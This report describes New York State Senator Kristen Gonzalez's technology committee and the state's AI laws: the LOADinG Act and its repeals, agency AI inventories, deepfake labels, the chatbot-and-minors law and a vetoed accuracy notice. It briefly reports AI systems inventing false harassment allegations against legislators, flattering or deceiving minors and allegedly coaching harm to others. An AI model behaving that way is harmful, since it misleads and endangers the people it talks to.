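# Kristen Gonzalez and the New York Senate Internet and Technology Committee

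## Kristen Gonzalez, her committee and the sides in New York's AI debate

Kristen Gonzalez is a Democratic state senator from New York City who has chaired the New York Senate's Internet and Technology Committee since 2023. The committee considers many of the state's bills on artificial intelligence, and Gonzalez sponsors a good number of them. Her best-known law is the LOADinG Act of 2024, which deals with automated decisions by state agencies. Few of the state's AI bills reach the governor. City Journal (2026), a policy magazine that opposes most of them, counted more than 180 AI bills in New York in the first three months of 2026, double California's number.

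Gonzalez worked in technology before she ran for office. Her campaign biography, Gonzalez for NY's *About Kristen*, mentions a job as a product manager and a citywide campaign she launched for public internet. New York State Senate's *About Kristen Gonzalez* lists earlier jobs with Senator Chuck Schumer, the Obama White House and the New York City Council. In 2022 she ran for an open Senate seat as a democratic socialist. Redistricting during the campaign moved her candidacy from District 17 to District 59, which includes waterfront neighborhoods of Queens, Brooklyn and Manhattan. She won the August primary with 58 percent of the vote, against 33 percent for Elizabeth Crowley, a former City Council member. City & State's *Left-wing movement expands its grip on NYC with state Democratic primary victory* (2022) treated the November election as a formality, and she won it easily.

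Gonzalez became chair of the Internet and Technology Committee as soon as she entered the Senate, according to a law firm's list of that year's chairs (Manatt, *NYS Legislature Announces Committee Leadership as 2023 Session Convenes*, 2023). The post probably looked modest. Four years earlier the Senate had only a subcommittee on the subject (Katinas, *With Democrats Taking Power, Brooklyn Senators Head Committees*, 2018), and Gonzalez's early cause as chair was broadband. City & State's *Internet access should be seen as a human right* (2023) describes her push for a bill to require internet service in all shelters, including those for asylum seekers. But OpenAI had released ChatGPT a month before her term began, and AI soon took up much of the committee's agenda.

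In January 2025 she also became chair of the Elections Committee (City & State, 2025). Both of her committees deal with AI-made recordings and images of candidates. She also works on technology policy with legislators from other states through a national task force on AI, cybersecurity and privacy that she described to PoliticsNY (2025).

Gonzalez, a Democrat, won a third term in November 2026 without a Republican opponent. Sharp (2026) reported in *Locals win re-election to state Senate as Democrats widen majority* that the party gained seats and will hold 48 of the 63 in January. Governor Kathy Hochul, also a Democrat, won re-election the same day. Gonzalez's position as committee chair is less settled, because Andrea Stewart-Cousins, the majority leader who appointed the chairs, died in late November, and a new leader will make the appointments for the 2027–28 term.

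Gonzalez explained what she wants from the committee most clearly in a March 2025 interview with Route Fifty, *Loading Act's author on New York's AI agenda*. She said the legislature had started with elections, moved on to the state's own agencies, and would now turn to private companies. She favored that order because she thought a government should hold itself to a high standard before it regulates anyone else. The next step was her New York AI Act, which covers systems that play a substantial part in decisions affecting a person's rights, liberties or welfare, and protects workers who report unlawful conduct. A companion proposal would let consumers opt out of such decisions or appeal them. Another would require certain businesses to send the state Department of Labor an impact assessment, a written examination of a system's purpose, accuracy, bias, security and risks. She said she wanted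 to govern the uses of the technology more than the technology itself. She also hoped that AI, used well, might make a four-day workweek possible.

Gonzalez argues that regulation is urgent because, she says, AI is already causing harm. In Pluribus News' *Kristen Gonzalez, on her sweeping N.Y. AI regulation bill*, she gave the example of UnitedHealthcare, saying the insurer used an AI tool with a 90 percent error rate to help decide on coverage. That figure is less certain than she made it sound, because it is an allegation from a 2023 class action over rehabilitation care, according to a note in the interview.

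### What the committee can and cannot do

In January 2026, Gonzalez convened a public hearing of the committee on high-risk uses of AI in the private sector. Unions, academics, advocates, community groups and members of the technology industry were invited, according to City & State's *State lawmakers are ready to try regulating the AI industry again* (2026). In May she published a report on the testimony and on what industry, labor and academics thought of her bill.

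The committee can also send bills back for changes. The sponsor usually makes the change, and the bill returns to committee with a new letter at the end of its number. The LOADinG Act passed as S7543-B, its third version, after S7543 and S7543-A.

The members may then vote on the bill. A favorable vote, called "reporting" the bill, moves it toward the full Senate, sometimes through a second committee if the bill costs money or creates penalties. Most bills never get that vote. The chair sets the agenda, and a bill left off it can stay in committee until the two-year session ends, after which the sponsor has to introduce it again. Control of the agenda is probably the chair's greatest power. The chair has less reason to worry about open votes, since Democrats outnumber Republicans five to two on the membership list in New York State Senate's *Internet and Technology*, which still includes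 a senator who left at the end of 2025.

The committee cannot fine a company or give orders to an agency. It also cannot schedule a vote of the full Senate, because the majority leader controls the floor. Many AI bills go to other committees because subject matter decides the first referral. A bill that amends labor law, for example, may go to the labor committee. Late in the session, the ordinary committees stop meeting, and the Rules Committee, which the majority leader chairs, takes over the bills that are still moving. Two notable AI measures of 2026 went through Rules: RAISE Act 2.0, a follow-up to the state's 2025 law on the safety of the most powerful AI models, and the bill to amend the LOADinG Act.

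Gonzalez's own priority bill, the New York AI Act, is a fair test of the chair's power. She had the hearing and the report, and in May 2026 she also co-hosted a week of AI events at the Capitol that closed with a briefing for legislators on the bill. It had not passed when the session ended in June, according to Route Fifty's *It was a pretty good year for regulating AI in New York* (2026), while her bill on chatbots and minors passed both houses.

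### From introduction to chapter amendment

Legislators usually introduce a New York bill in both houses, with a separate sponsor and number in each. Both versions go to committee. A bill that clears committee must be on members' desks in final form for three days before a vote, unless the governor certifies that it is urgent. Passage takes a majority of all the seats in each house, 32 in the Senate and 76 in the Assembly, and both houses must pass the same text.

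The governor's time to act on a bill starts when the legislature delivers it to her, which can be months after it passes. She then has ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign or veto it. If she does neither, it becomes law. After the legislature has adjourned for good, she has thirty days, and a bill she doesn't sign dies.

Both houses pass a large share of the year's bills shortly before the session ends in June. Sending them all to Governor Hochul at once would give her lawyers ten days to read hundreds of bills, so the legislature sends them in batches through the rest of the year. Legislators and the governor often agree on the timing, and difficult bills tend to go last. In June 2026, legislators passed a five-year ban on toys with built-in chatbots, which Hochul signed on November 24. They also passed a bill on large data centers that June, but it was still unsigned on November 10.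 *Gonzalez renews data center bill push as Rochester discussion brings debate closer* (2026) reports that Gonzalez was then traveling upstate to discuss the issue and urging Hochul to act.

In the months between a bill's passage and the governor's decision, companies that failed to stop it in the legislature can lobby the governor's staff, and supporters have to campaign again. In *New York still needs more AI regulation*, published in October, Gonzalez (2026) pressed Hochul on bills the legislature had passed four months earlier.

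The governor can only approve or reject an ordinary bill as a whole, but a chapter amendment lets her negotiate changes to it. The name comes from the chapter number each bill receives in that year's laws when it is enacted. The governor's lawyers tell the sponsors which changes would earn a signature. If the two sides agree, she signs the bill as passed and records the agreement in a memorandum. Early in the next session, the sponsors introduce a second bill containing the changes, both houses pass it, and she signs it, making the amended text law. The state constitution doesn't require the legislature to pass the second bill, but a sponsor who broke the agreement could expect a veto next time.

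The sponsor bargains from a weak position because by autumn the realistic alternative to a deal is often no law. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house, or 42 senators and 100 Assembly members, and New York's legislature hardly ever tries. In January 2027 Democrats will have enough members to override a veto, with 48 senators and 111 Assembly members, which may lead sponsors to bargain a little harder. But a bill vetoed in 2026 would still have to pass again from the start.

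Hochul signed the LOADinG Act in December 2024 on these terms, and the amendment followed in February 2025. Gonzalez told Route Fifty that she was proud to have got "a chapter version" signed. City & State wrote that the negotiated changes "largely gutted many of the regulations". Readers need the amended text, not just the press release from the day of signing, to judge which description of the deal is more accurate.

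### Four positions

Gonzalez and her allies want the law to require companies and agencies to audit their AI systems, and to give anyone who suffers discrimination or serious harm from one the right to sue, known as a private right of action. She told Pluribus News that the point was "to shift power towards people". Unions want protection for workers whose jobs or pay might be decided by software. *LOADinG Act will ensure state uses AI responsibly* (2024), a Times Union opinion piece carried on the state AFL-CIO's website, argues that automated tools need oversight because government decisions affect civil rights and basic services such as health care and housing. Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, wants enforceable limits on what chatbots can do with minors.

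Hochul wants the AI industry to grow in New York, with guardrails aimed at particular dangers. She has put state money into AI research. *New York needs balance in AI*, an Innovate Long Island opinion piece against the RAISE Act, quotes her prediction that leadership in the industry would decide who leads "the next era of human history". She is most willing to act when children or elections are at stake. Willard and Campbell (2026), in *WNYC's Jon Campbell discusses how Gov. Hochul has positioned herself*, report that she signed the toy ban after vetoing another AI bill, and that she described the ban as part of her effort to protect kids from unregulated AI. In July 2026, she issued an executive order pausing certain permits for the largest new data centers. The threshold associated with her pause is 50 megawatts, while the legislature's bill generally starts at 20.

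The technology industry says it accepts regulation if the rules are narrow and the same everywhere. It argues that broad duties most hurt young companies that cannot afford compliance staff, and push investment to other states. The opinion piece in Innovate Long Island warned that a proposal as broad as the RAISE Act could freeze innovation in a state whose largest city has more than 2,000 AI startups. Companies fight hardest against provisions that allow private lawsuits. Trade groups such as NetChoice, which has taken several states to court over their internet laws, also argue that the First Amendment limits how far a state can restrict what appears online or make companies publish warnings they disagree with.

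Federal opponents of state AI laws want one national policy. They argue that fifty sets of rules would slow American companies in a race with China, and that a single large state could set terms for the whole country. House Republicans proposed a ten-year moratorium on most state AI laws in May 2025. That December, President Trump issued an executive order that, according to the New York Law Journal (2025), warned states to avoid regulating AI or risk a lawsuit. Hochul signed the RAISE Act anyway. The federal side wants preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law, which an executive order cannot achieve without an act of Congress or a rule that Congress has authorized. Gonzalez also objects to a patchwork of state laws, which she told Pluribus News "isn't sustainable", but she wants states to coordinate their bills while Congress has passed nothing to replace them.

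## The LOADinG Act and state agencies' use of automated decisions

The LOADinG Act binds the state's own agencies, while the federal dispute over state AI laws is mostly about rules for companies. The pressure to weaken the act came from Governor Hochul's office. Since December 2024, Hochul has signed four laws on agencies' use of automated decisions, all sponsored by Gonzalez. Two of them were chapter amendments, and each removed most of the oversight that the law before it had created.

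| Law | Signed | Main effect | Main duties due to begin |
|---|---|---|---|
| S7543-B/A9430-B, the LOADinG Act | December 21, 2024 | Required human review and impact assessments at state agencies; protected state jobs | December 21, 2025 |
| S822/A433, first chapter amendment | February 14, 2025 | Removed review and assessments; added an AI inventory and lists of employment tools | July 1, 2025 |
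| S7599-C/A8295-D, the expansion | December 19, 2025 | Restored assessments and applied them to local government too | December 2026 |
| S8831, second chapter amendment | February 13, 2026 | Removed assessments again; extended job protections to local government | On signing |

Suppose a state housing agency uses software to rank applicants for a state-funded benefit and offers help in that order. The state AFL-CIO says that AI tools already decide applications for public housing, according to Silicon UK's *New York Agencies Must Publish AI Assessments Under New Law*.

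### What the 2024 act required

The final text, the New York State Assembly's *Legislative oversight of automated decision-making in government act* (2024), defined an automated decision-making system as any software that used algorithms, computational models or AI to automate, support or replace human decisions. This included machine learning and programs that apply fixed rules, but not spreadsheets, spellcheckers or tools for internal tasks such as ordering office supplies.

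Under the LOADinG Act, a state agency could not use an automated decision-making system to deliver public assistance benefits unless it kept the system under meaningful human review. The same rule applied to work that affected a person's legal rights or materially affected their liberties, safety or welfare. Reviewers had to understand the system's risks and limitations, be trained to use it, and have the authority to change its decisions. An agency also could not buy a system for these purposes without arranging the same review. The rule on use also bound contractors acting for the agency.

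The agency also needed an impact assessment, signed by someone responsible for the human review. The assessment had to describe the system's training data and test for accuracy, bias, security weaknesses and foreseeable misuse. The agency had to repeat it at least every two years, and before any change that might alter the system's results. The agency had to send each assessment to the governor and legislative leaders thirty days before putting the system into use, and publish it online. Agencies could redact some details for privacy or security, but had to explain publicly how they had made that decision.

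If an assessment found biased or discriminatory outcomes, the agency had to stop using the system and any information it had produced. In the housing example, an agency that found the software was pushing disabled applicants down the list would have had to stop using both the software and its existing rankings. The act named no body to enforce these requirements, however, and set no penalty for agencies that ignored them.

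News reports, such as ABC News' *New York state government to monitor its use of AI*, said agencies could not automate decisions about unemployment benefits or child care assistance without human monitoring. The act's text is less clear. Its list of public assistance benefits included both, but the same definition excluded any federal program, even one that the state administers. Unemployment insurance is a joint federal and state program, and federal grants pay for much of the state's child care assistance, so an agency could have argued that neither counted as a public assistance benefit. The act separately required human review of decisions with a material impact on a person's welfare, with no exclusion for federal programs, and a claimant could have argued that losing unemployment benefits has such an impact. The claimant's reading looks stronger to a layperson, but no court had to decide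 because the rule never took effect. The housing agency would have faced the same question if it had ranked applicants for federal rent vouchers.

### Two sets of duties that never took effect

The 2024 act gave agencies a year to prepare. Hochul signed the first chapter amendment eight weeks later, on February 14, 2025, according to the newsletter Byte Back. The amending bill, as the New York State Assembly printed it, removed the human-review rule, the limits on procurement, and the impact assessments. It also brought the law's starting date forward to July 1, 2025. As a result, Public.Law's *N.Y. State Technology Law Section 403* (2025) marks the old section on impact assessments "Effective and Repealed July 1, 2025".

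The amendment instead requires two kinds of disclosure. Each state agency must list on its website any automated employment decision-making tool it uses, meaning software that materially automates or replaces human decisions about hiring, pay, discipline, promotion or dismissal. Software that only supports such decisions is no longer covered. The Office of Information Technology Services (ITS), which sets technology policy for state agencies, must also keep a public inventory of AI systems that may "directly impact the public".

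The housing software belongs in that inventory if it uses machine learning. The statute (New York State Senate, *Artificial intelligence (AI) inventory*) covers decisions about housing and eligibility for government benefits, among others, but excludes basic automation and fixed if-then rules. An agency that ranked applicants with a simple points formula would have needed human review and an impact assessment under the 2024 act, but under the amendment it probably doesn't have to list the formula in the inventory.

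City & State's word "gutted" is therefore fair for decisions about the public, and Gonzalez's phrase "a chapter version" understates the change. New York State United Teachers (2025), a teachers' union that supported the act, said in a June 2025 memo that the February amendment had required continued human review of AI systems, when it had removed that requirement.

The union was writing in support of S7599, Gonzalez's attempt to restore what she had given up. The bill cleared her committee 6–1, then passed the Senate 59–0 and the Assembly 143–2, according to LegiScan's *NY S07599* (2025). The final text, which the New York State Assembly (2025) printed as A8295-D, restored impact assessments with the same tests, two-year cycle and duty to stop using a biased tool. They would apply to counties, cities, villages, school districts and public universities as well as state agencies. All of these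 would also have to list their automated decision-making tools online.

The 2024 act had prohibited agencies from using certain systems without human review, and the new text only partly restored that requirement. It required an assessment from an agency that wanted to use a tool "permitted" under the previous section with human review, but that section covered only disclosure and did not permit or prohibit anything. A housing agency with no human reviewer could therefore have argued that it did not have to do an assessment. The drafters probably copied the 2024 wording without restoring the ban it depended on.

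Hochul signed the bill on December 19, 2025. The assessments were again a year away, starting in December 2026 (New York State Senate, *Impact assessments*, 2025). On February 13, 2026, she signed S8831, which repealed the requirements for the assessments, the lists of tools and a one-time report to the legislature on systems already in use (New York State Senate, 2026).

Local governments, school districts and public universities now have to list only their employment tools, and only "to the extent feasible". Their first lists are due on December 30, 2026, and the requirement expires on July 1, 2028, so there will be only two rounds unless the legislature renews it. State agencies' lists and the AI inventory have no expiry date. The housing agency is again subject to the rules of February 2025. A county that used the same software to rank applicants would not have to disclose it under these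 laws.

The expansion had created a second inventory, for automated decision-making tools, in section 103-f of the State Technology Law. Unlike the assessments, it took effect as soon as Hochul signed. Agencies could hardly have complied that year, because the first posting was due eleven days after she signed and their entries were due sixty days before the posting. S8831 repealed the inventory provision outright, but in mid-2026 the New York State Senate's *Automated decision-making tool inventory* (2026) still showed it as section 103-f*2, with a note that it would be repealed on July 1, 2028. The New York State Senate's *Automated Decision-making In Government Agencies* (2026) had the same note on the repealed article about assessments.

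The most likely explanation is an editing mistake. Another clause of S8831 makes the whole 2025 law expire on July 1, 2028, and the code's editors seem to have applied that date to the parts S8831 had already repealed. The signed bill overrides the website, so ITS has no duty to keep the second inventory.

### Job protections

The law's protections for public employees have grown while the rest of it has shrunk. The bill had no employment provisions until June 3, 2024, three days before it passed, according to *New York's LOADinG Act*, a critical brief from the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank.

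Under the 2024 act, an agency's use of an automated system could not cause state employees to lose jobs, hours or pay, or transfer their existing duties to the system. The act also protected work that employees would ordinarily do in the future. Its first amendment dropped the protection for future work and moved the other protections into the Civil Service Law, where they apply only to AI systems that meet the inventory's definition. The amendment also set the 2028 expiry date. The expansion then covered schools and public universities, and S8831 added employees of counties, cities, towns and villages. These protections do not apply to private employers, which are the subject of a separate proposal, the AI Labor Information Act.

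Under the ban on transferring duties, if six employees rank housing applications by hand, the agency cannot give that work to an AI system, even if it moves all six to other jobs at the same pay. The Civil Service Employees Association, a public-sector union, says no other state has similar protections.

Critics think there is a good reason for that. The Empire Center's *Unions reprogram NYS to do less with more* reports that the number of state clerical workers fell from about 43,400 in 1988 to about 14,700 in 2023 as technology improved, and that automated tolling replaced about 2,000 toll collectors. The Empire Center expects the act to make services slower and more expensive. The Manhattan Institute adds that managers will avoid useful AI because nobody knows how a court would interpret "displacement".

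The law's wording supports the critics, but there is little evidence yet of the effects they predict. The Manhattan Institute found no formal dispute under the law. The closest case was in Nassau County, where the Civil Service Employees Association complained in September 2025 that the district attorney's office had automated case-entry work and reduced members' overtime. The union relied on collective bargaining law because the LOADinG Act did not yet cover counties.

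### The arguments for binding review and for disclosure

Gonzalez said the 2024 act would give the state "clear processes and standards" for adopting automated systems. In a letter urging Hochul to sign the expansion, Lyons (2025), the legislative director of the Public Employees Federation, wrote that existing AI applications had made significant errors. He also wrote that discrimination was a greater concern when the public did not know which programs agencies used, so he wanted periodic reviews. New York State United Teachers argued that people should make the decisions that could alter other people's lives. Both unions also had jobs to protect, as Lyons said, but errors and bias would matter even if no public employee's job were at risk.

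Hochul's published reasons are less detailed. In her approval memo for the 2024 act (number 97), she said changes were needed to regulate automated systems "appropriately". She mentioned clearer disclosures and respect for existing union agreements, according to *New law will require state agencies to monitor use of generative AI* (Justin, 2024). The passages that Justin and the Empire Center quoted don't explain why human review was removed. The sponsor's memo for the first amendment cited concern that parts of the act were unnecessarily burdensome. The Manhattan Institute's history of the four laws cites a sponsor's memo that called the second removal "a negotiated change", but quotes no reason from Hochul's approval memo (number 86).

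The complaint about burden has some basis in the bill texts. An assessment had to outline ways to reduce any differences it found between groups, but an agency had to stop using the system as soon as bias was found, which left no time to try those fixes. The expansion would have imposed the same tests on small villages and fire districts, many of which have no technical staff. These problems are a good reason to exempt small bodies and allow time for repairs, but a weaker reason to remove review from large state agencies that decide who gets a benefit.

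The governor's side could also point out that agencies already had rules. In 2024, ITS issued a statewide policy on acceptable uses of AI that calls for human oversight and risk assessments. If agencies followed it, a statute would add little.

### What the audit and the first inventory found

The state comptroller, New York's elected auditor, published an audit of the policy in April 2025. According to New York Focus' *New York Is struggling to track its own AI use*, the auditors found that the policy's guidance was inadequate as of late 2024 and that "non-existent training" left agencies ill-equipped to identify their own AI. They also predicted that the coming inventory would miss some uses. According to the Manhattan Institute's summary, the state also had no process for checking whether agencies obeyed the human-oversight rules. ITS revised the policy in March 2025 in response, so the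 audit describes an earlier version. The 2024 act would have dealt with part of the problem, because it required a responsible employee to sign each assessment and the agency to publish it.

ITS posted the first inventory on December 30, 2025. Agencies had begun reporting under the policy in March, and the statute, which took effect in July, legally required the inventory and set its publication date. Only 13 of the state's roughly 100 agencies reported systems that could directly affect the public. They listed 19 programs, ranging from Google Translate to companion robots for lonely older people.

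New York Focus compared the list with contracts, public announcements and earlier reporting, and found several known programs missing.

| Missing from the inventory | Reply to New York Focus |
|---|---|
| Facial recognition that the Department of Motor Vehicles has used against fraud since 2010 | None |
| The State Police's use of Dataminr, an AI threat monitor | Its AI use follows state policy; Dataminr is for notifications, not criminal investigations |
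| A contractor's software for monitoring and training caseworkers at the Office of Children and Family Services | None |
| Chatbots at seven county social services departments | Onondaga County did not take part in 2025 but plans to in the next round; the other six did not reply |

Some gaps may be lawful, because the inventory excludes purely internal tools, agencies can ask ITS to withhold entries for privacy or security, and the statute covers state agencies rather than counties. The missing Dataminr entry is harder to justify, because the state's homeland security division listed its own use of the same product. Omitting facial recognition is also questionable, since the statute names computer vision as a kind of AI.

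Dru Rai, the director of ITS, told a budget hearing in February 2026 that the list was probably "smaller than it should be", but was not sure whether withheld entries were the reason. An ITS spokesperson later defended the state's record on transparency and said the office had given agencies more training and documentation. ITS has not independently checked the entries it published. The second inventory, the first since the new training, is due on December 30, 2026.

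Gonzalez blamed Hochul for weakening the original transparency rules and letting the state withhold details. The 2024 act also allowed redactions, but only with a published explanation. The inventory statute requires none, so outsiders cannot tell whether a missing system was withheld deliberately or left out by mistake.

Agencies were already legally required to inventory their AI systems, but the inventory was thin and left out well-known ones. This suggests that disclosure alone does not tell the public much about how agencies use AI. An agency that doesn't recognize its software as AI is also unlikely to test it for bias, and the 2024 act had no penalty for failing to do so. Gonzalez's rules would have needed training and an enforcer to work well.

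Her case is stronger for systems that agencies do disclose. The Labor Department listed Eightfold, a hiring platform it uses to match job seekers with openings. Eightfold faces a lawsuit over potentially illegal screening. The department says it has completed a risk assessment, which the 2024 act would probably have required it to publish. When Gonzalez asked Rai how ITS was managing such risks, Rai said that agencies "are responsible for taking the risk". In June 2026 ITS dropped a rule that would have made certain agencies, including the Labor Department, do their risk assessments with ITS. ITS could do that on its own because the rule was only policy. If the duty had been in the statute, removing it would have needed a vote of both houses.

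## Chatbots, political deepfakes and warning notices

New York has wide freedom to decide how its own agencies use software. The First Amendment limits the state much more when it tells companies and political campaigns what their AI systems may generate or what warnings they must show. Gonzalez has sponsored bills that do both. Hochul signed the ones on political deepfakes and chatbots for minors, but in November 2026 she vetoed a bill that would have required AI systems to warn users of possible errors.

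### Political deepfakes

A deepfake is a realistic recording or image, made or altered with AI, of something that did not happen. Hochul, not Gonzalez, proposed New York's rule on deepfakes in campaigns, and the legislature passed it in the 2024 budget, according to Greenberg Traurig's *NY Law Amended to Restrict AI Deceptive Practices in Elections*. Gonzalez had introduced her own bill that February, which would have let candidates go to court over deepfakes of themselves. LegiScan's *NY S08631* (2024) shows that it never reached a vote of the full Senate.

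Her contribution to the law was S9678, which narrowed the rule by rewriting its main paragraph and took effect on June 28, 2024. The budget version, as quoted by the Washington Examiner, covered anyone who "knows or should know" that a political message contains deceptive media. The text in AGORA's *New York SB 9678 (Materially Deceptive Media in Political Communications)* (2024) covers only people with actual knowledge, and it drops a condition that websites and publications make a good-faith effort to check material supplied by others.

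The deepfake rule applies to media that a reasonable person could not tell from reality, by sight or by sound, and that shows something that did not happen or significantly changes something that did. Anyone who knowingly distributes such media in a political message must label it as "manipulated", in type no smaller than the other text on the screen. In audio, a speaker must give the warning at the beginning and end, and every two minutes in longer recordings. Satire, parody and some news coverage are exempt. Candidates can ask a court to stop an unlabeled deepfake of themselves, but they must prove by clear and convincing evidence that the media is deceptive.

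In May 2026, Bruce Blakeman, the Republican candidate for governor, posted a cartoon in the style of *South Park* in which AI copies of the voices of Hochul and New York City's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, defended higher energy costs. After a reporter asked about it, his campaign called the video satire and tagged the post "Made with AI", but did not label the video itself. In City & State's *Hochul said what???* (2026), election lawyer Sarah Steiner said the audio was misleading, whatever the campaign called it, because an average viewer could take it for real.

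A cartoon can still meet the definition, because a convincing voice is enough. But Blakeman has a good answer to Steiner. The exemption covers deceptive media that is also satire, so misleading people cannot be enough to disqualify a video. In August the state Democratic chair filed a complaint about Blakeman's AI ads (Hughes, 2026, *Democrats file complaint over Blakeman's AI-generated campaign ads*). No court had applied the rule when City & State wrote about the cartoon.

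Courts have ruled against similar laws. In January 2026 a court struck down Hawaii's law as a content-based restriction on speech that fit no First Amendment exception, according to the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2026). MediaPost's *Montana Deepfake Law Likely Unconstitutional, Judge Rules* (2026) reported a similar ruling in September on disclaimers for negative political ads. California also lost, although the court accepted that the state had a compelling interest in honest elections, according to AEI's *Babylon Bee 1, California 0*.

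New York's rule looks vulnerable to the same legal challenge. It applies all year, while Hawaii's applied only in election season, and its type-size requirement is nearly as demanding. Hawaii's law also carried criminal penalties and required people to cite the original sources of edited media, so New York could argue that its rule is milder. In October 2025, a federal judge refused to block some of New York's rules on political ads, but Bloomberg Law's *NY Political Ad Requirements Withstand Legal Challenge* (2025) shows that the case was about naming the people who pay for ads, a kind of disclosure the Supreme Court has long accepted.

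Assemblymember Clyde Vanel, a Queens Democrat, has proposed going further. His bill, New York State Assembly's *A. 10715* (2026), would ban deepfakes meant to influence an election, even if they are labeled, from the start of petitioning until the day after the vote, unless the person depicted consents in writing. The libertarian Reason Foundation argues in *New York's proposed political deepfake ban suppresses speech* that such a ban would violate the First Amendment and that people outside the state could easily evade it.

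### The committee's February 2026 meeting

The Internet and Technology Committee held its first meeting of the 2026 session on February 25 and approved 11 bills, seven of them sponsored by Gonzalez. New York State Senate's *AI Chatbot Ban for Minors Passes Internet & Technology Committee* (2026) focused mainly on S9051, on chatbots and minors, and S7263, on chatbots that impersonate licensed professionals. The committee also approved S934-A, which required a notice that AI output may be inaccurate.

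Gonzalez's other four bills would create a chief AI officer for the state, require multifactor authentication on government networks, strengthen data security and order a report on telework. Two bills from Senator Andrew Gounardes would make companies attach origin data to AI-made content and disclose what they train their systems on. The last two dealt with facial recognition and police use of biometric surveillance.

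### What chatbots may not say to minors

Gonzalez developed S9051 with Common Sense Media and Attorney General Letitia James's office. A month before the committee vote, Character.AI and Google settled several lawsuits over chatbots that minors had used, in some cases with fatal results. Both houses passed the bill unanimously in June, and Hochul signed it on October 28, six days before the election.

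New York already had a law on companion chatbots, which simulate a continuing personal relationship with the user. Since November 2025, companies have had to look for signs of suicidal thoughts, refer users to crisis services and remind them every three hours that they are not talking to a person, as WSHU (2025) reported. The new law regulates the conversation itself. New York State Senate's *S. 9051-B* (2026) lists twelve "unsafe AI companion features", and bars a chatbot from:

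- suggesting that it is human, alive or has human emotions, or misleading minors about being a machine
- claiming a personal or professional relationship with the user, or a role of authority
- presenting output as its own opinions or as emotional appeals, flattering the user, or asking unprompted questions about feelings
- using health or personal information that the user gave in an earlier session or more than twelve hours before
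- promoting or facilitating suicide, self-harm, disordered eating or drug and alcohol abuse
- encouraging secrecy, isolation or avoidance of help from professionals and trusted adults
- producing sexually explicit material, or putting engagement ahead of its safety guardrails

The attorney general can add other features that simulate companionship or deceive minors.

Despite its title, the law covers general assistants such as ChatGPT as well as companion chatbots. It applies to any generative AI system that people can talk or write to and that gives "ongoing, adaptive responses". Customer-service bots and research or technical tools are exempt only if they cannot discuss anything else. A business's internal systems are exempt too.

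The age rules make the law broader still, because an adult who declines an age check must get the restricted version. A company can offer the listed features only if the user is an adult and the company has confirmed this by an approved method. The attorney general's rules will determine which methods are approved. Until those rules are in force, a company can accept a user's statement that they are under 18, but not that they are an adult. The company must offer more than one method, including one that either needs no government ID or keeps the user anonymous to the company. It must delete the information collected for the check immediately unless another law requires keeping it.

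Only the attorney general can enforce the law. She can seek damages and up to $25,000 per violation, as well as court orders, including orders to destroy unlawfully obtained data and algorithms trained on it. New York State Senate's *S. 9051* (2026), the bill Gonzalez introduced in January, was tougher than the law in some ways and milder in others.

| Subject | As introduced | As signed |
|---|---|---|
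| Lawsuits | Injured people could sue; courts would presume that a chatbot which encouraged self-harm contributed to it | Attorney general only |
| Chatbots calling themselves "I" or "me" | Banned | Allowed |
| Flattery | Banned if put ahead of the user's safety | Banned |
| Promoting serious physical harm to others | Banned | Not listed |
| Age checks | At least one method | More than one; claiming to be an adult is not enough |
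| Start | 180 days after signing | January 1, 2027 |

The legislature made these changes itself. The second version, New York State Senate's *S. 9051-A* (2026), dropped private lawsuits and the ban on "I" before the bill reached Hochul. The third dropped the ban on promoting harm to others. This is odd because one of the eight states that sued OpenAI in October 2026 alleged that ChatGPT had coached people to hurt others, according to Gioino (2026), in *New York just banned AI chatbots from pretending to be human*. The fixed start date gives companies about nine weeks from the signing, whereas the original wording would have given them until late April.

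James Steyer, who runs Common Sense Media, called the law the country's strongest on AI safety for children. His organization's survey found that 72 percent of teenagers had used an AI companion and 52 percent did so regularly (Yanes, 2026, *New law signed by Hochul bans AI chatbots pretending to be human*). The survey shows that use is common, but not how often it causes harm. The case for the law rests more on individual deaths, such as that of 16-year-old Adam Raine, whose parents are suing OpenAI and welcomed the law.

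The ban's main weakness is its wording. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit, told the Associated Press that several categories were broad or undefined, which made it hard to know "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins" (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*).

Some of the results look unintended. If a 15-year-old mentions a nut allergy on Monday and asks for a recipe on Wednesday, the chatbot apparently cannot take the allergy into account. It also cannot use an earlier statement by the teenager about wanting to die. A history program that lets students interview a simulated Abraham Lincoln probably breaks the ban on posing as a human character. James could choose not to pursue such cases, but a company facing $25,000 per violation may not want to rely on that.

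The trade group NetChoice has already opposed a similar Connecticut proposal on free-speech grounds. That proposal would have stopped AI companions from putting validation of a user's beliefs ahead of accuracy. NetChoice argued that the state would have to decide what was true in conversations about politics or religion, and that companies could not tell what was illegal. New York's ban on flattery is more open to the objection about vagueness than to the one about truth, since a chatbot can flatter someone without getting any facts wrong. The bans on sexual material and encouraging suicide would be easier to defend. If a court struck down one clause, the rest of the law would stand.

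### The vetoed accuracy notice

In 2024, Meta's AI system invented sexual harassment allegations against several state legislators, including Gonzalez and Vanel. The two responded with a bill requiring AI companies to warn users about errors. The Senate passed the first version that year, but it ran out of time in the Assembly, according to Byte Back's *Analyzing New York's Generative AI Warnings Bill*. The next version, A3411, passed the Assembly in January 2026 and the Senate in March, almost unanimously.

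Trade groups then asked Hochul to veto the bill. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA, 2026) objected that it required companies to "consistently apprise" users that output might be "inaccurate and/or inappropriate", and that it left "inappropriate" and other key terms vague and undefined. The association said a voice assistant might have to repeat the warning before every answer, until users stopped listening. It also called mandatory warnings compelled speech, which it said courts allow only when the science is beyond dispute.

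Part of that letter attacked a version of the bill that the legislature had not passed. The quoted words come from New York State Assembly's *A. 3411-A* (2025), the version NetChoice had opposed as vague and too broad. Hochul received New York State Assembly's *A. 3411-B* (2025), which required only a clear and conspicuous notice on the user interface that output "may be inaccurate". The mistake is understandable because the Assembly's own online summary still used some of the old wording.

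Other objections do apply to the final text, which had no exemptions, did not explain how a voice-only system should "display" a notice, and set a penalty of up to $1,000 for each user each time. A company that failed to warn 100,000 users once could have owed $100 million. The compelled-speech argument is weaker than CCIA made it sound. Since 1985, the Supreme Court has allowed states to require purely factual, uncontroversial information in advertising, and few people dispute that AI makes mistakes. It is less clear whether that rule extends to a product's interface.

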